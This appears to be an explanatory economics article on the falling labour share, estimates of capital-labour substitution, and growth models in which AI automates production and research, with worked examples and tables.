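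Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers emphasise workers' loss of bargaining power. They estimated how much more workers earned than they could have elsewhere, thanks to unions or to employers that shared their profits. This extra pay fell from 12% of nonfinancial corporations' net output in the early 1980s to 6% in the 2010s, enough to explain the whole fall in those firms' labour share. The timing fits less well, because much of the fall in union membership came before most of the decline in the labour share. Membership in private firms fell from about 17% of workers in 1983 to 9% in 2000, and to about 6% since.

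Supporters of this view often point to the gap between productivity and pay. Reuters cites Economic Policy Institute figures showing that productivity rose by more than 90% between 1980 and 2025 while hourly pay rose by 33%. But a gap between productivity and average pay is largely another way of describing a falling labour share, so it can't show what caused the fall.

### Too many explanations

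Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, conclude that the research explains the fall "many times over". One reason is that most studies compare industries, firms or countries. Larger falls in industries with more imports show how those industries differed from others, but not what would have happened to the whole economy without the imports. The causes also overlap. Cheap computing helped large retailers to grow and to manage foreign suppliers, so researchers in three separate studies can each attribute the same lost percentage point to a different cause.

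| Explanation | Estimated contribution | Part due to machines doing more of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper capital goods | About half of the global fall | About half, but only if σ is above one |
| Automation outpacing new tasks | About 10% of the labour share, 1987–2017 | All of it, with other causes possibly mixed in |
| Superstar firms | Most of the American fall, 1982–2012 | Not estimated |
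| Pure profits | More than the whole fall | None |
| Imports | 3.3 of 3.9 points | None |
| Weaker bargaining power | Up to the whole fall | None |

Estimates of automation's part therefore range from none of the fall to all of it. Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate of half explicitly accounts for rising profits, but it relies on a high elasticity that most other studies contradict. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate doesn't rely on a high elasticity, but it may include profits. Automation probably contributed, but nobody has established how much. Grossman and Oberfield say the profession "is not close to a consensus answer".

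### The fall since 2020

The New York Fed's economists found that the latest fall, between 2019 and 2024, came entirely from changes within industries, not from output moving towards industries with low labour shares. The same was true in 1999–2004 and 2007–2012. The economists divided the economy into fourteen sectors and used the payroll share, which leaves out benefits. Output shifted between sectors at the start of the pandemic, but this soon eased and contributed little or nothing to the fall.

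This is evidence against the idea that the average fell simply because the technology sector grew. It doesn't rule out superstar firms as a cause, because a shift in sales from one retailer to another counts as a change within retail. The New York Fed also finds little sign that this decline will develop differently from earlier ones, but the labour share didn't recover after either of the previous two recessions.

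The decomposition also stops before much of the fall. Scheid gives a labour share of 55.3% for early 2025, so the share in nonfarm business has fallen by roughly 2 points since then. Part of that drop may be temporary. Prices rose quickly in 2026, partly because of oil, and the labour share falls when pay takes time to catch up.

Profits have risen sharply over the same years. Domestic corporate profits before tax reached 13.2% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. Employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6%. The figures don't show how much of the increase is pure profit. According to a Federal Reserve note on profit margins (2023), profit per unit is the price minus labour and non-labour costs, so margins can widen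 because a cost such as depreciation grew slowly.

### Has AI contributed?

AI arrived too late to have caused most of the decline. The labour share in nonfarm business has fallen 10.9 points since early 2000. It had already fallen by about 6 to 8 points by early 2017, years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, extends the timing argument to recent years. He told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, that the productivity gains behind record profit margins largely predate the AI boom and came from a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and restraint in hiring. Adoption figures partly support him. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) reports a Census Bureau survey which found that 18% of American firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI between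 November 2025 and January 2026. His argument is weaker for the latest 2-point fall in workers' share, which happened while AI adoption was spreading.

AI can also lower the labour share without automating anyone's job. Information-technology companies earned about 30% of the profits of the S&P 500 over the past year, up from less than 20% before the pandemic, and the Hindustan Times article links much of this to spending on AI infrastructure. These companies employ few people for their size. Alphabet, for example, earned about six times as much as Walmart last year with less than a tenth of the staff. The income chip makers earn from the scarcity of their products is largely pure profit, which competition could erode.

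The most direct American evidence on AI's use comes from Makridis and Johnston, who compared industries within states from 2017 to 2024, using records that cover over 95% of employers. They measured exposure to generative AI by each industry's mix of occupations before the pandemic. By 2024, an industry one standard deviation more exposed had about 10% more output, 3.9% more employment and a 4.8% larger wage bill. With wages at 60% of output, workers received about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output.

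Makridis and Johnston put the resulting fall in the labour share at 5 percentage points. Their own figures imply a fall of about 3 points, from 60% to 57.2% (60% × 1.048/1.10). This smaller estimate doesn't apply to the whole economy, because it measures the difference between more and less exposed industries.

The effects also begin in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. Makridis and Johnston attribute the early start to business tools such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. But exposed industries employ many office workers, and the pandemic and low interest rates may have affected them differently from other industries. Studies of hiring face a similar problem. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by Iscenko and Millet in which job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, as interest rates rose.

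Research elsewhere gives mixed results. Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025), in *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions*, studied AI patents in 273 regions between 2000 and 2017. They estimate that AI lowered the labour share by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points from an average of 52%, mainly by holding down the wages of medium- and high-skilled workers. Their data predate generative AI, and patents show where firms invent AI rather than where they use it.

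*Artificial Intelligence and Labor Income Share* finds the opposite among listed Chinese firms. A 10-point rise in its index of AI adoption went with a 2.3-point rise in labour's share, apparently because AI made skilled workers more valuable. That rise is about 17% of the sample average, which implies an average labour share of only 13 or 14%, so the study's measure must differ from the one in the national accounts. Its AI index is also based on the text of annual reports, in which firms may exaggerate their use of AI.

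Spending records show substitution more clearly. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) tracked American firms' payments to AI providers and online freelance marketplaces between 2021 and 2025. Firms that had relied heavily on freelancers replaced each dollar of this labour with about 3 cents of AI. The other 97 cents went to profit, lower prices or other spending. Automation can therefore raise profits much more than it raises payments for machines, at least until competitors adopt the same tools and prices fall. Online freelancing is a small market that suits AI unusually well, and Stevens warns against generalising to the whole economy.

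Most employers report much less change. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, which is higher than the Census Bureau's figure, but over 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) also found little sign of a near-term fall in total American employment, although large companies expected to cut staff.

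Karabarbounis suggests in the Hindustan Times article that AI could lower the labour share without reducing employment, if it takes over tasks from highly paid people who then find lower-paid work. Nobody has yet measured the size of this effect. On current evidence, AI has contributed only to the last 2 or 3 points of the fall, and the profits of companies that supply AI may explain more of those points than the work it has taken over.

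## Why does growth speed up when machines can do the work?

Automation can speed up growth through investment alone, even if research carries on as before. An economy that produces more can invest more in new machines, which raise output again. This feedback loop already operates, but it weakens because machines need people to work alongside them. Trammell and Korinek analyse what happens to the loop when machines can replace those people.

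### Machines that need workers

A hypothetical country has output of 100 a year and capital worth 300. It invests 20% of its output, and 5% of its capital wears out each year. Of the 20 it invests, 15 replaces worn-out machines and 5 pays for additional ones. Its technology and workforce stay the same, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ, is 0.5, so the two are gross complements.

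Each additional machine adds less output than the one before, because fewer people are free to run it, while the cost of replacing worn-out machines rises in proportion to the capital stock. Growth stops when capital reaches 450 and output 112.5, because all of the 22.5 the country then invests each year goes on replacements. With σ at one, the Cobb-Douglas case, output ends up about 15% higher instead of 12.5%, but growth still stops.

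Better technology keeps the loop going. In the Cobb-Douglas function with a constant workforce, output grows at the rate of technology, g_A, plus α times the growth rate of capital. Because the country invests a constant share of its output, capital eventually grows as fast as output does. If g is their common growth rate, then g = g_A + αg, and therefore

g = g_A/(1−α).

Dividing by 1−α adds up the rounds of the loop. A 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%, which raises investment and eventually the capital stock by 1%. The larger stock raises output by another α%, which raises the capital stock by a further α%, and so on. If α is one third, the total increase in output is 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …, or 1.5%. If α is 0.95, each round is almost as large as the one before, and the total is 20%.

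The table applies the formula to technology that improves by 1% a year.

| Capital's share, α | Share left for everything else | Long-run growth per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 67% | 1.5% | 46 years |
| 1/2 | 50% | 2% | 35 years |
| 0.8 | 20% | 5% | 14 years |
| 0.95 | 5% | 20% | 3.5 years |

Automation that cut the labour share from 67% to 50% would be a huge social change, yet it would add only half a percentage point to long-run growth. Raising capital's share from 80% to 95% would add 15 points. Trammell and Korinek use 95% as their example because they leave 5% of income for land and other natural resources, which machines can't replace.

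Each row shows a steady growth rate, so moving down the table raises growth to a new rate but doesn't make it accelerate forever. The economy can take a very long time to reach the new rate. Suppose α jumped overnight from one third to 0.95 in the country above, with output unchanged at first and technology improving by 1% a year. Growth would start at 2.6%, because capital would still be growing by 1.7% a year. Growth would be about 6% after 50 years and 9.5% after 100. For growth to accelerate faster, the country would need machines that produce more for their cost as well as machines that can do more of the work.

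### Machines that can replace anyone

At α = 1 the formula divides by zero, so no steady rate exists. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this extreme with the simplest production function in which machines can do everything that people do:

Y = A·K + B·L.

Here B is what one worker produces in a year, and A, which earlier stood for total factor productivity, is now what one unit of capital produces in a year. If machines build machines, A is the number of copies that one machine can make in a year. Machines and people are perfect substitutes, so another machine adds A to output however few workers there are. The loop therefore no longer weakens, and if A is high enough, output grows exponentially even with no improvement in technology.

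Once machines produce nearly everything, capital's yearly growth rate is the share of output invested times A, the output per unit of capital, minus the share of capital that wears out. The table uses 20% for investment and 5% for wear, although people might save more or less in such an economy.

| Yearly output of machines worth $1 | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|
| 11 cents | none |
| 50 cents | 5% |
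| $1 | 15% |
| $2 | 35% |

The top row resembles the present. In a country where capital earns a third of income and is worth three years of output, another dollar of capital adds about 11 cents a year to output. If machines became perfect substitutes for people at that productivity, investment would not be enough to replace worn-out machines, and growth would stop unless technology improved further. Trammell and Korinek allow for this by excluding economies in which A is very low or people save almost nothing.

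Investment alone is less able to sustain growth when machines are gross but imperfect substitutes for labour. With σ at 2 in the same country, the yearly output from another dollar of capital falls to less than 4 cents as capital accumulates. For investment alone to sustain growth, the elasticity must therefore be above one and the machines must also be productive enough to cover their own replacement and expansion.

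If A keeps rising, growth eventually accelerates. When machines produce $1 a year for each dollar they cost, the economy grows by 15% a year. If the machines improve by 2% a year, growth reaches 35% after 35 years and keeps rising. In Trammell and Korinek's more dramatic illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second. This growth accelerates, but it isn't explosive in the strict sense because output is finite at every date.

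Jones and Tonetti calculate that the productivity of capital (A) in American private business as a whole fell by 1.0% a year between 1950 and 2023, while that of labour rose by 2.3%. They attribute the fall to automation, which spread the available capital over more and more tasks. If they are right, this drag on growth would disappear once machines did everything, because there would be no further tasks to spread capital over.

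Inventors' profit incentives, which have favoured labour-augmenting technology, would also change. Trammell and Korinek expect inventors to turn to improving machines once labour is no longer the bottleneck, and A would then rise faster than in the past.

The labour share in this economy is B·L/(A·K + B·L), which falls towards zero as capital accumulates. If workers produce 60 and machines 40, and the machines' output doubles every five years, the labour share falls from 60% to 27% after ten years, 9% after twenty and 2% after thirty. Workers as a group still earn 60, so they are no poorer but have received none of the growth.

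### Robots that become worth building

An economy could reach this stage without any breakthrough in robotics. In another of Trammell and Korinek's models, engineers already know how to build a robot that can do any job, but it costs too much to be worth using. As technology in general improves, wages rise while the price of the robot stays the same, until using the robot is cheaper than hiring people.

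For example, suppose pay is $80,000 a year, a robot that replaces one worker costs $1.8 million, and other equipment earns about 11% of its cost each year, as in the country above. The robot would earn only 4.4%, so nobody would buy one. If pay grows by 2% a year, it reaches $200,000 after 46 years, and the robot then earns 11% too. If the robot's price also falls by 5% a year, firms start buying after 13 years.

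From then on, firms divide their investment between ordinary equipment and robots, and capital can substitute for labour without limit. Growth starts from its old rate, because the first robots earn no higher return than ordinary equipment. It then accelerates as technology improves and capital's share of income rises towards 100%.

The effect on pay is quicker. Before the switch, investment raises wages by giving each worker more equipment. After it, additional capital no longer raises wages, which grow at g_A minus α times the rate at which robots improve for their price. If g_A is 1% and α is one third, wages grow by 1.5% a year before the switch. Afterwards they grow by 1% a year if robots don't improve, and fall if robots improve by more than 3% a year.

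In a 1962 book on nineteenth-century American and British technology, H. J. Habakkuk argued that high wages encourage automation. More recently, David Hémous and Morten Olsen built a model in which automation makes up a growing share of innovations, as *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* notes.

Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth with a collapsing labour share is likely at some point, whether or not current data show any sign of it. They assume that someone can build, at some price, a machine that can do all human work, and that this price does not rise in step with wages. If making these machines took a lot of skilled labour, each wage increase would make them more expensive, and the switch from workers to machines would come much later or not at all.

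### Rapid growth with a constant labour share

Fast growth and a stable labour share can coexist in one special case. Suppose machines can build machines without people, but people and machines still work together to make consumer goods. The stock of capital then grows quickly, as in the economy with perfect substitutes. If consumer goods have a Cobb-Douglas production function, 15% annual growth in capital raises their output by α times 15% a year, which is 5% when α is one third.

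Workers still receive two thirds of the income from consumer goods, so their pay also rises by 5% a year. The growing number of machines doesn't shrink labour's share of total income, because their price falls to match. If the machines also become better at building machines, consumption and pay both accelerate.

Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it requires σ in consumer goods to be exactly one. If σ is lower, consumption remains limited by how productive workers are, however many machines there are. If σ is higher, the labour share falls. But a σ close to one would produce a similar path for some time, so it is worth watching the industries that make capital goods as well as the labour share of the whole economy. In unfinished work, one of them has examined the supply chains for robots and computer equipment and found little evidence of a growth explosion beginning there.

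### What happens to pay

Average pay is the labour share multiplied by output per worker, so it rises when output per worker grows more than enough to offset the fall in the share. If automation cuts the labour share from 60% to 54%, output per worker has to rise by just over 11% to keep average pay the same. Autor and Kausik estimate that in the United States each 1% fall in the labour share raises wages by about 2.4%. They expect further automation to raise average pay in all twelve rich countries they studied.

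The reasoning is sound for a competitive economy, but those numbers depend on the units in which Autor and Kausik measure capital. Automation increases the weight on capital in their formula, and they measure capital in dollars per hour of work. If they measured it in thousands of dollars per hour, the same calculation would show pay falling along with the labour share. They also note that a fall in the labour share caused by market power would lower wages directly, with no gain in output to make up for it.

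Wages can fall if better robots draw investment away from workers. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, robots make some goods on their own and people using equipment make others. When robots improve, owners move capital from equipment to robots, so each worker has less equipment. With α at one third, wages rise only if workers' productivity grows more than half as fast as robots' productivity. Scarce land makes a fall in wages more likely.

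If robots and people are imperfect substitutes, and capital does not move away from workers in this way, rapid accumulation raises average pay. Like immigrants whose skills differ from those of the existing population, the robots compete with some workers but make the others more valuable. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, models AI as a separate kind of capital and finds that it lowers wages only if it replaces labour far more easily than standard estimates suggest.

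### How easily capital has replaced labour so far

All of these results depend on σ, which economists have tried to estimate for more than half a century. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. Their average was 0.9, close enough to one to make the Cobb-Douglas function look reasonable.

Gechert and colleagues argue that the average published elasticity is far too high, mainly because of publication bias. A study with noisy data finds a statistically significant elasticity only if its estimate happens to be large. If researchers publish only significant results, the noisiest published studies will report the largest elasticities. Gechert and colleagues found this pattern, and correcting for it lowered the average to 0.5.

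Two choices of method reduced the estimate further. Gechert and colleagues gave more weight to studies that compare industries, because comparisons between countries tend to produce higher values. They also preferred studies that look at how firms respond to the cost of capital, and not only at wages. Their best estimate is 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval that extends up to 0.6. This estimate depends more on their judgement than the figure of 0.5 does, because, as they acknowledge, other economists might define good practice differently.

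Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, started from individual American factories to produce an estimate for manufacturing as a whole. It combines two effects of rising wages. Each factory may replace some workers with machines, and sales may shift towards factories that already employed few workers. Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, found that the productivity of capital tends to fall when that of labour rises. He suggests that tasks moving between people and machines might explain this, which fits Jones and Tonetti's account of automation.

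The main recent dissent concerns computers and software. Jerbashian (2026), in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, separated information technology and intellectual property from traditional capital in data from nine European countries from 1996 to 2020. Information technology and intellectual property together were gross substitutes for labour, while traditional capital was a gross complement.

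| Estimate | What it covers | Elasticity σ |
|---|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues | 121 studies, plain average | 0.9 |
| | corrected for publication bias | 0.5 |
| | with their preferred methods | 0.3 |
| Oberfield and Raval | American manufacturing | 0.5–0.7 |
| Young, as Jones and Tonetti report | American industries | about 0.4–0.5 |
| Autor and Kausik | United States, 1954–2019 | 0.92 |
| | eleven other rich countries | 0.72 |
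| Karabarbounis and Neiman | comparison across countries | about 1.25 |
| Jerbashian | information technology and intellectual property, Europe | above 1 |

Most of the evidence puts σ below one. Karabarbounis and Neiman's higher figure comes from comparing countries, the approach that Gechert and colleagues found to inflate estimates. Whether σ is 0.3 or 0.9 matters little for growth. In the country at the start of this section, investment without better technology would eventually raise output by 10% if σ were 0.3 and by about 15% if it were 0.9, and growth would stop in both cases.

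Jerbashian's result is harder to dismiss, because computers and software resemble AI more closely than lathes and lorries do. But American data on computers point the other way. Jones and Tonetti show that computers' share of income in private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing power became vastly more plentiful as that share fell, which indicates that computers are a gross complement to other inputs. The two findings don't directly conflict, because Jones and Tonetti compare computers with everything else in production, whereas Jerbashian compares a wider category, which includes intellectual property, with labour alone.

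### Why an old elasticity may not last

Estimates from past data describe the machines that existed at the time. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* makes this point about Oberfield and Raval's figure, which measures how traditional capital replaces labour. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that a single elasticity for the whole economy reveals little about AI because it averages over so many kinds of capital. Capital includes warehouses and delivery vans as well as language models, which can do work the others can't, such as drafting a contract.

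The elasticity, σ, also depends on how many tasks firms would automate if wages rose. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a machine or a person can do a given task, and firms choose the cheaper. When wages rise relative to the cost of machines, firms automate the tasks that machines can now do for less. If machines and people cost nearly the same for only a few tasks, a rise in wages changes little and estimates of σ are low. If AI brought the two costs close together for many office tasks at once, the same rise in wages would lead firms to replace far more labour, and a new estimate of σ would be higher. The economy would still depend on any tasks that only people could do.

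The change could be abrupt. In Trammell and Korinek's robot model, the elasticity σ is exactly one while robots are too expensive and infinite once they are worth buying. An economist with a century of data from before the switch would estimate an elasticity of one and see no sign that it was about to change. In that model, a more useful warning sign is how the cost of a machine that can do a whole job compares with the pay of the person who does it now.

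## What changes when machines also do the research?

Even when machines do all the production, improving them takes research. The examples so far took the pace of that research as given. If machines can do research too, higher output can fund more research, and the resulting technology raises output again. Trammell and Korinek expect this to speed up the transformation of the economy, but say that automating research "may not produce it in isolation". The main obstacle is that new ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

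### Why steady growth has needed ever more researchers

An idea production function is a formula for how fast technology improves with a given amount of research. A simple version of the one that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 is

g_A = R / A^β,

where g_A is the growth rate of technology, R is research effort in suitable units, and A is the level that technology has already reached. The exponent β measures diminishing returns to research. If β is 1, doubling the level of technology means that it takes twice as many researchers to produce the same percentage growth as before. If β is 3, it takes eight times as many.

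Many growth models, including Paul Romer's influential one of 1990, set β at zero. A constant number of researchers then produces constant growth forever, and a government that pays for more researchers raises the growth rate permanently. With β above zero, growth stays steady only if research effort keeps up with A^β. Research effort must therefore grow β times as fast as technology, which gives

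g_A = g_R / β,

where g_R is the growth rate of research effort. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Technology comes from research that people in the economy choose to do, but its long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, and so eventually on population.

Suppose β is 3.1, technology is improving by 1.5% a year, and the number of researchers stops growing. Technology would still improve, but its growth rate would keep falling, halving within about 22 years and dropping below 0.5% within 50.

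A single large increase in research would not change the long-run growth rate either. If AI gave the world ten times as many researchers overnight, and their number then grew at its old rate, technology would improve much faster for a while before growth returned to its old rate. Technology would end up about 2.1 times as advanced as it would have been otherwise (10 to the power of 1/3.1). For growth to keep accelerating, better technology has to increase research by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

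### How much harder ideas have become to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated β by comparing the growth of technology with research effort. For the whole American economy, they measured the output of research as total factor productivity growth. They measured effort as spending on research, software and other intellectual property, divided by the average earnings of college-educated men. Dividing by earnings gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, so higher salaries alone don't count as more effort.

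Research effort measured this way rose by a factor of 23 between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century, or 4.3% a year. Productivity growth fell by a little over 40% in the same period. Growth per researcher, which Bloom and colleagues call research productivity, therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. Since total factor productivity grew by about 1.5% a year on average, β is roughly 5 divided by 1.5, or 3.4 using unrounded figures. In the published version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) put it at 3.1.

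The β for computer chips is very different. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a growth rate of 35% a year. Research effort at chip firms and their equipment suppliers rose by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year. Dividing 6.8 by 35 gives a β of about 0.2.

The table shows these and other estimates from the 2017 version. The ranges for crops reflect two ways of counting agricultural research.

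| What improves | Years | Change in research productivity, per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −4.4% to −7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | +1.3% to −3.4% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
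| Sales of listed US firms | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, yet chips have by far the lowest positive β. β measures how much harder research gets for a given improvement, and chips improved enormously. Each time the number of transistors on a chip doubled, the next doubling needed only about 15% more research effort to arrive as quickly. In the economy as a whole, each doubling of total factor productivity means it takes nearly nine times as much research to keep productivity growing at the same rate. Research productivity in chips fell so quickly because firms invested heavily in research that continued to bring returns.

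The figure for the whole economy is harder to interpret. Some economists argued in the late 1990s that a growing economy spreads its researchers over more and more products. The national total could then rise while each product kept the same number of researchers and improved at the same rate. Bloom and colleagues tested this by studying individual crops, diseases and firms, and found falling research productivity almost everywhere. They concede that research into entirely new products might be as productive as ever, but think this unlikely.

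They also mention two possible causes other than ideas running out. Firms may be doing more "defensive" research, which protects their market position without advancing technology, and governments have cut back on basic research relative to GDP. If either matters much, the 3.1 figure overstates how hard ideas have become to find, and automated research would do more for growth than it implies.

### Automated research with a single kind of technology

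*Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) starts with an economy that has only one kind of technology, A. Production uses labour and capital, as in the Cobb-Douglas function, and so does research. Whether growth explodes depends on what happens when technology improves slightly.

If technology improves by 1% while the number of people stays the same, output rises by 1% directly, and eventually by 1/(1−α)% once the economy has invested some of the gain. Davidson and colleagues set α, capital's exponent in production, at 0.4, so output and capital eventually rise by about 1.67%. Laboratories get a proportionate share of the new capital, but capital's exponent in research is only 0.1, because research relies mostly on people, so research effort rises by about 0.17%. The improvement in technology also makes the next ideas about 3.1% harder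 to find, so the growth rate of technology falls by nearly 3%, for example from 1.5% to 1.46%.

Growth explodes only if the increase in research effort is larger than the increase in difficulty. The condition is

β × (1−α) < capital's exponent in research,

where 1−α is the labour share in the production of goods and services. With these values, the left side is 3.1 × 0.6, or 1.86, and the right side is 0.1. The condition fails by a factor of almost 19.

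Automating research alone may not be enough to make growth explode. If machines did all the research, capital's exponent in research would rise from 0.1 to 1, but the condition for explosive growth would still fail because 1.86 is above 1. By the same formula, the labour share in production would have to fall below 1/3.1, or about 32%, for the condition to hold.

Fully automated research would still make a large difference. A 1% improvement in technology would pay for enough research to produce another 0.54%, which would lead to a further 0.29%, and so on, for a total of about 2.2%. With today's mostly human research, the total is less than 1.1%.

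Whether growth explodes depends heavily on β. With fully automated research and a labour share of 60%, growth explodes if β is below 1.67. For β to be that low, the estimate for the whole economy would have to be almost twice the true value. An error that large is possible if much of the growth in research spending since the 1930s was defensive or wasted.

The same reasoning applies to the loop between people and ideas that may have sped up growth before 1900. In that model, a 1% improvement in technology supported 3% more people, and β was 1, so ideas came faster than they got harder to find. If β had been 3.1, the loop would have narrowly failed to make growth explode. Davidson and colleagues ask why farm machinery didn't seem to cause an explosion, since tractors produced more food, which could feed more people, who could invent better tractors. They suggest that diminishing returns were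 too strong, or that farm machinery may have helped to start an explosion that is still under way.

### Adding software and chips

AI research differs from other research because its products can do research themselves. Davidson and colleagues therefore split technology into three kinds. Software quality, S, is how much work an AI system does with a given amount of computation. Hardware quality, H, is how many calculations a chip performs. Total factor productivity, A, covers every other technology.

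AI labour, the amount of work that AI can do, is software quality multiplied by hardware quality and by the number of chips. A 1% increase in any of the three adds 1% to AI labour. In each sector, AI performs a fixed fraction of the tasks that people would otherwise do. This fraction is f_Y in the production of goods and services, f_S in software research, f_H in hardware research and f_A in all other research.

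The condition for explosive growth is

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)·β_A) > 1.

The left side is the percentage of additional AI labour that the economy ends up producing in response to an initial increase of 1%. It consists of four effects:

- **Production (f_Y).** With 1% more AI labour, the total labour going into production effectively rises by f_Y%. Output rises by the same percentage once capital has caught up, so the economy buys f_Y% more chips.
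- **Software research (f_S/β_S).** Research effort rises by f_S%. Software improves until the growing difficulty of research has absorbed this additional effort, which happens when software is f_S/β_S% better.
- **Hardware research (f_H/β_H).** Chips improve by f_H/β_H% for the same reason.
- **Other research (f_A/((1−α)·β_A)).** Total factor productivity rises by f_A/β_A%. Dividing by 1−α gives the eventual rise in output, which again pays for that many more chips.

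If the four effects add up to more than 1%, each round of the loop is larger than the last, and growth accelerates without limit. If they add up to less, each round is smaller, and the loop fades unless the human population grows.

Davidson and colleagues use a β_H of 0.2 and a β_A of about 3.1, both from Bloom and colleagues, and they round β_S to 1. With α at 0.4, the condition becomes

f_Y + f_S + 5·f_H + 0.54·f_A > 1.

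Automation in hardware research therefore counts five times as much as the same amount in software research or production, and more than nine times as much as the same amount in other research. Dividing 1 by the number in front of each automated share gives its threshold.

| Where machines do the work | Calculation | Share they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere, to the same extent | 1 / (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.54) | 13% |
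| Software and hardware research | 1 / (1 + 5) | 17% |
| Hardware research alone | 1 / 5 | 20% |
| Software research alone | 1 / 1 | 100%, exactly at the borderline |
| Production alone | 1 / 1 | 100%, exactly at the borderline |
| Other research alone | 0.54 at most | not possible |

The row for production matches the economy in which machines can replace anyone. Growth accelerates there only if the machines keep improving. The row for other research matches the case with a single technology. Automating all other research contributes 0.54, so machines would also have to take over 46% of the work people do in production. That would lower the labour share from 60% to 32%, the same threshold as before.

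Only tasks that machines do instead of people count towards the thresholds. A chip designer who asks an AI system to check her calculations but does the design herself has automated only the checking. In this model, the automated share of tasks equals AI's share of spending on human and AI labour. If AI did a fifth of the tasks in chip research, chip firms would spend a fifth of their research labour budget on AI.

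### A singularity within six years

In their 2026 working paper, Davidson and colleagues calibrated the model to trends in AI progress and then simulated it, assuming that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in every other sector. The simulation reached a singularity, when the model's output becomes infinite, within six years.

The condition explains why growth explodes in this case. Software research contributes 1, production 0.05, hardware research 0.25 and other research 0.03, for a total of 1.33. Hardware research makes up most of the contribution from outside software research. If only software research were automated, the total would be exactly 1. If all four sectors, including software research, were only 5% automated, it would be 0.38. With 5% automation in the other three sectors, growth explodes once machines do just over two thirds of software research.

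The time until the singularity also depends on the initial growth rate, so a total above 1 doesn't by itself imply an early date. The explosive economy with e = 0.1, which takes 500 years to reach the singularity from a starting rate of 2%, would take only ten from 100%. AI software and computing power have grown far faster than GDP, so a simulation that starts from their trends reaches the singularity much sooner than one that starts from GDP growth.

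The six-year figure assumes all of this automation, so it is not a forecast from today. The 2025 presentation also lists delays that the model leaves out, such as the time needed to build new capital and the cost of expanding it quickly. Better chip designs add nothing to AI labour until factories have made the chips. Including these delays would probably make the period longer than six years, but it wouldn't necessarily change whether growth explodes. The presentation also leaves out the incentives of individual firms, which may invest too little in research because competitors can copy the results.

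### How much the thresholds depend on the numbers

Whether automating software research is enough by itself depends on the value of β_S for software, which is close to the borderline. Davidson and colleagues took this value from work by Erdil and co-authors, who estimated that a 1% rise in research effort improves Stockfish, a chess program, by 0.825% and other software by about 1.3%. These figures correspond to a β_S of 1.2 and 0.77, respectively. Automating 77% of software research is enough if β_S is 0.77, but even complete automation falls short if it is 1.2.

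The value for chips matters more for the other thresholds, and it depends on which firms' research counts as chip research. Firms such as IBM and Samsung make many products, and Intel's patents have spread well beyond semiconductors, so Bloom and colleagues tried several methods. When they counted each firm's research in proportion to the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, research effort rose only eightfold, which implies a β_H of 0.14. When they counted only Intel's research, effort rose 347-fold, which implies 0.39.

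The blog Nintil raises the possibility that Intel is driving the result, and that the data show some companies getting worse at research rather than ideas getting harder to find. If so, the true β_H would be lower than 0.2, and growth would explode with less automation. But Intel's extreme figure is poor evidence for either a higher or a lower β_H, because Intel was a new company in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending, and its research was bound to grow much faster than the industry's.

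A more serious problem is that Bloom and colleagues counted transistors, but the model requires calculations per chip. They also assumed that chips improved by 35% a year throughout, although engineers have long debated whether progress is slowing. If the relevant improvement were 20% a year with the same growth in research, β_H would be 0.34, and machines would have to do 34% of hardware research instead of 20%. Davidson and colleagues looked for signs that diminishing returns in chip research had become stronger over time and found none.

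Researchers working in parallel may also duplicate one another's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes" and model it by raising research effort to a power λ below 1. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers increases the flow of ideas by only 68%.

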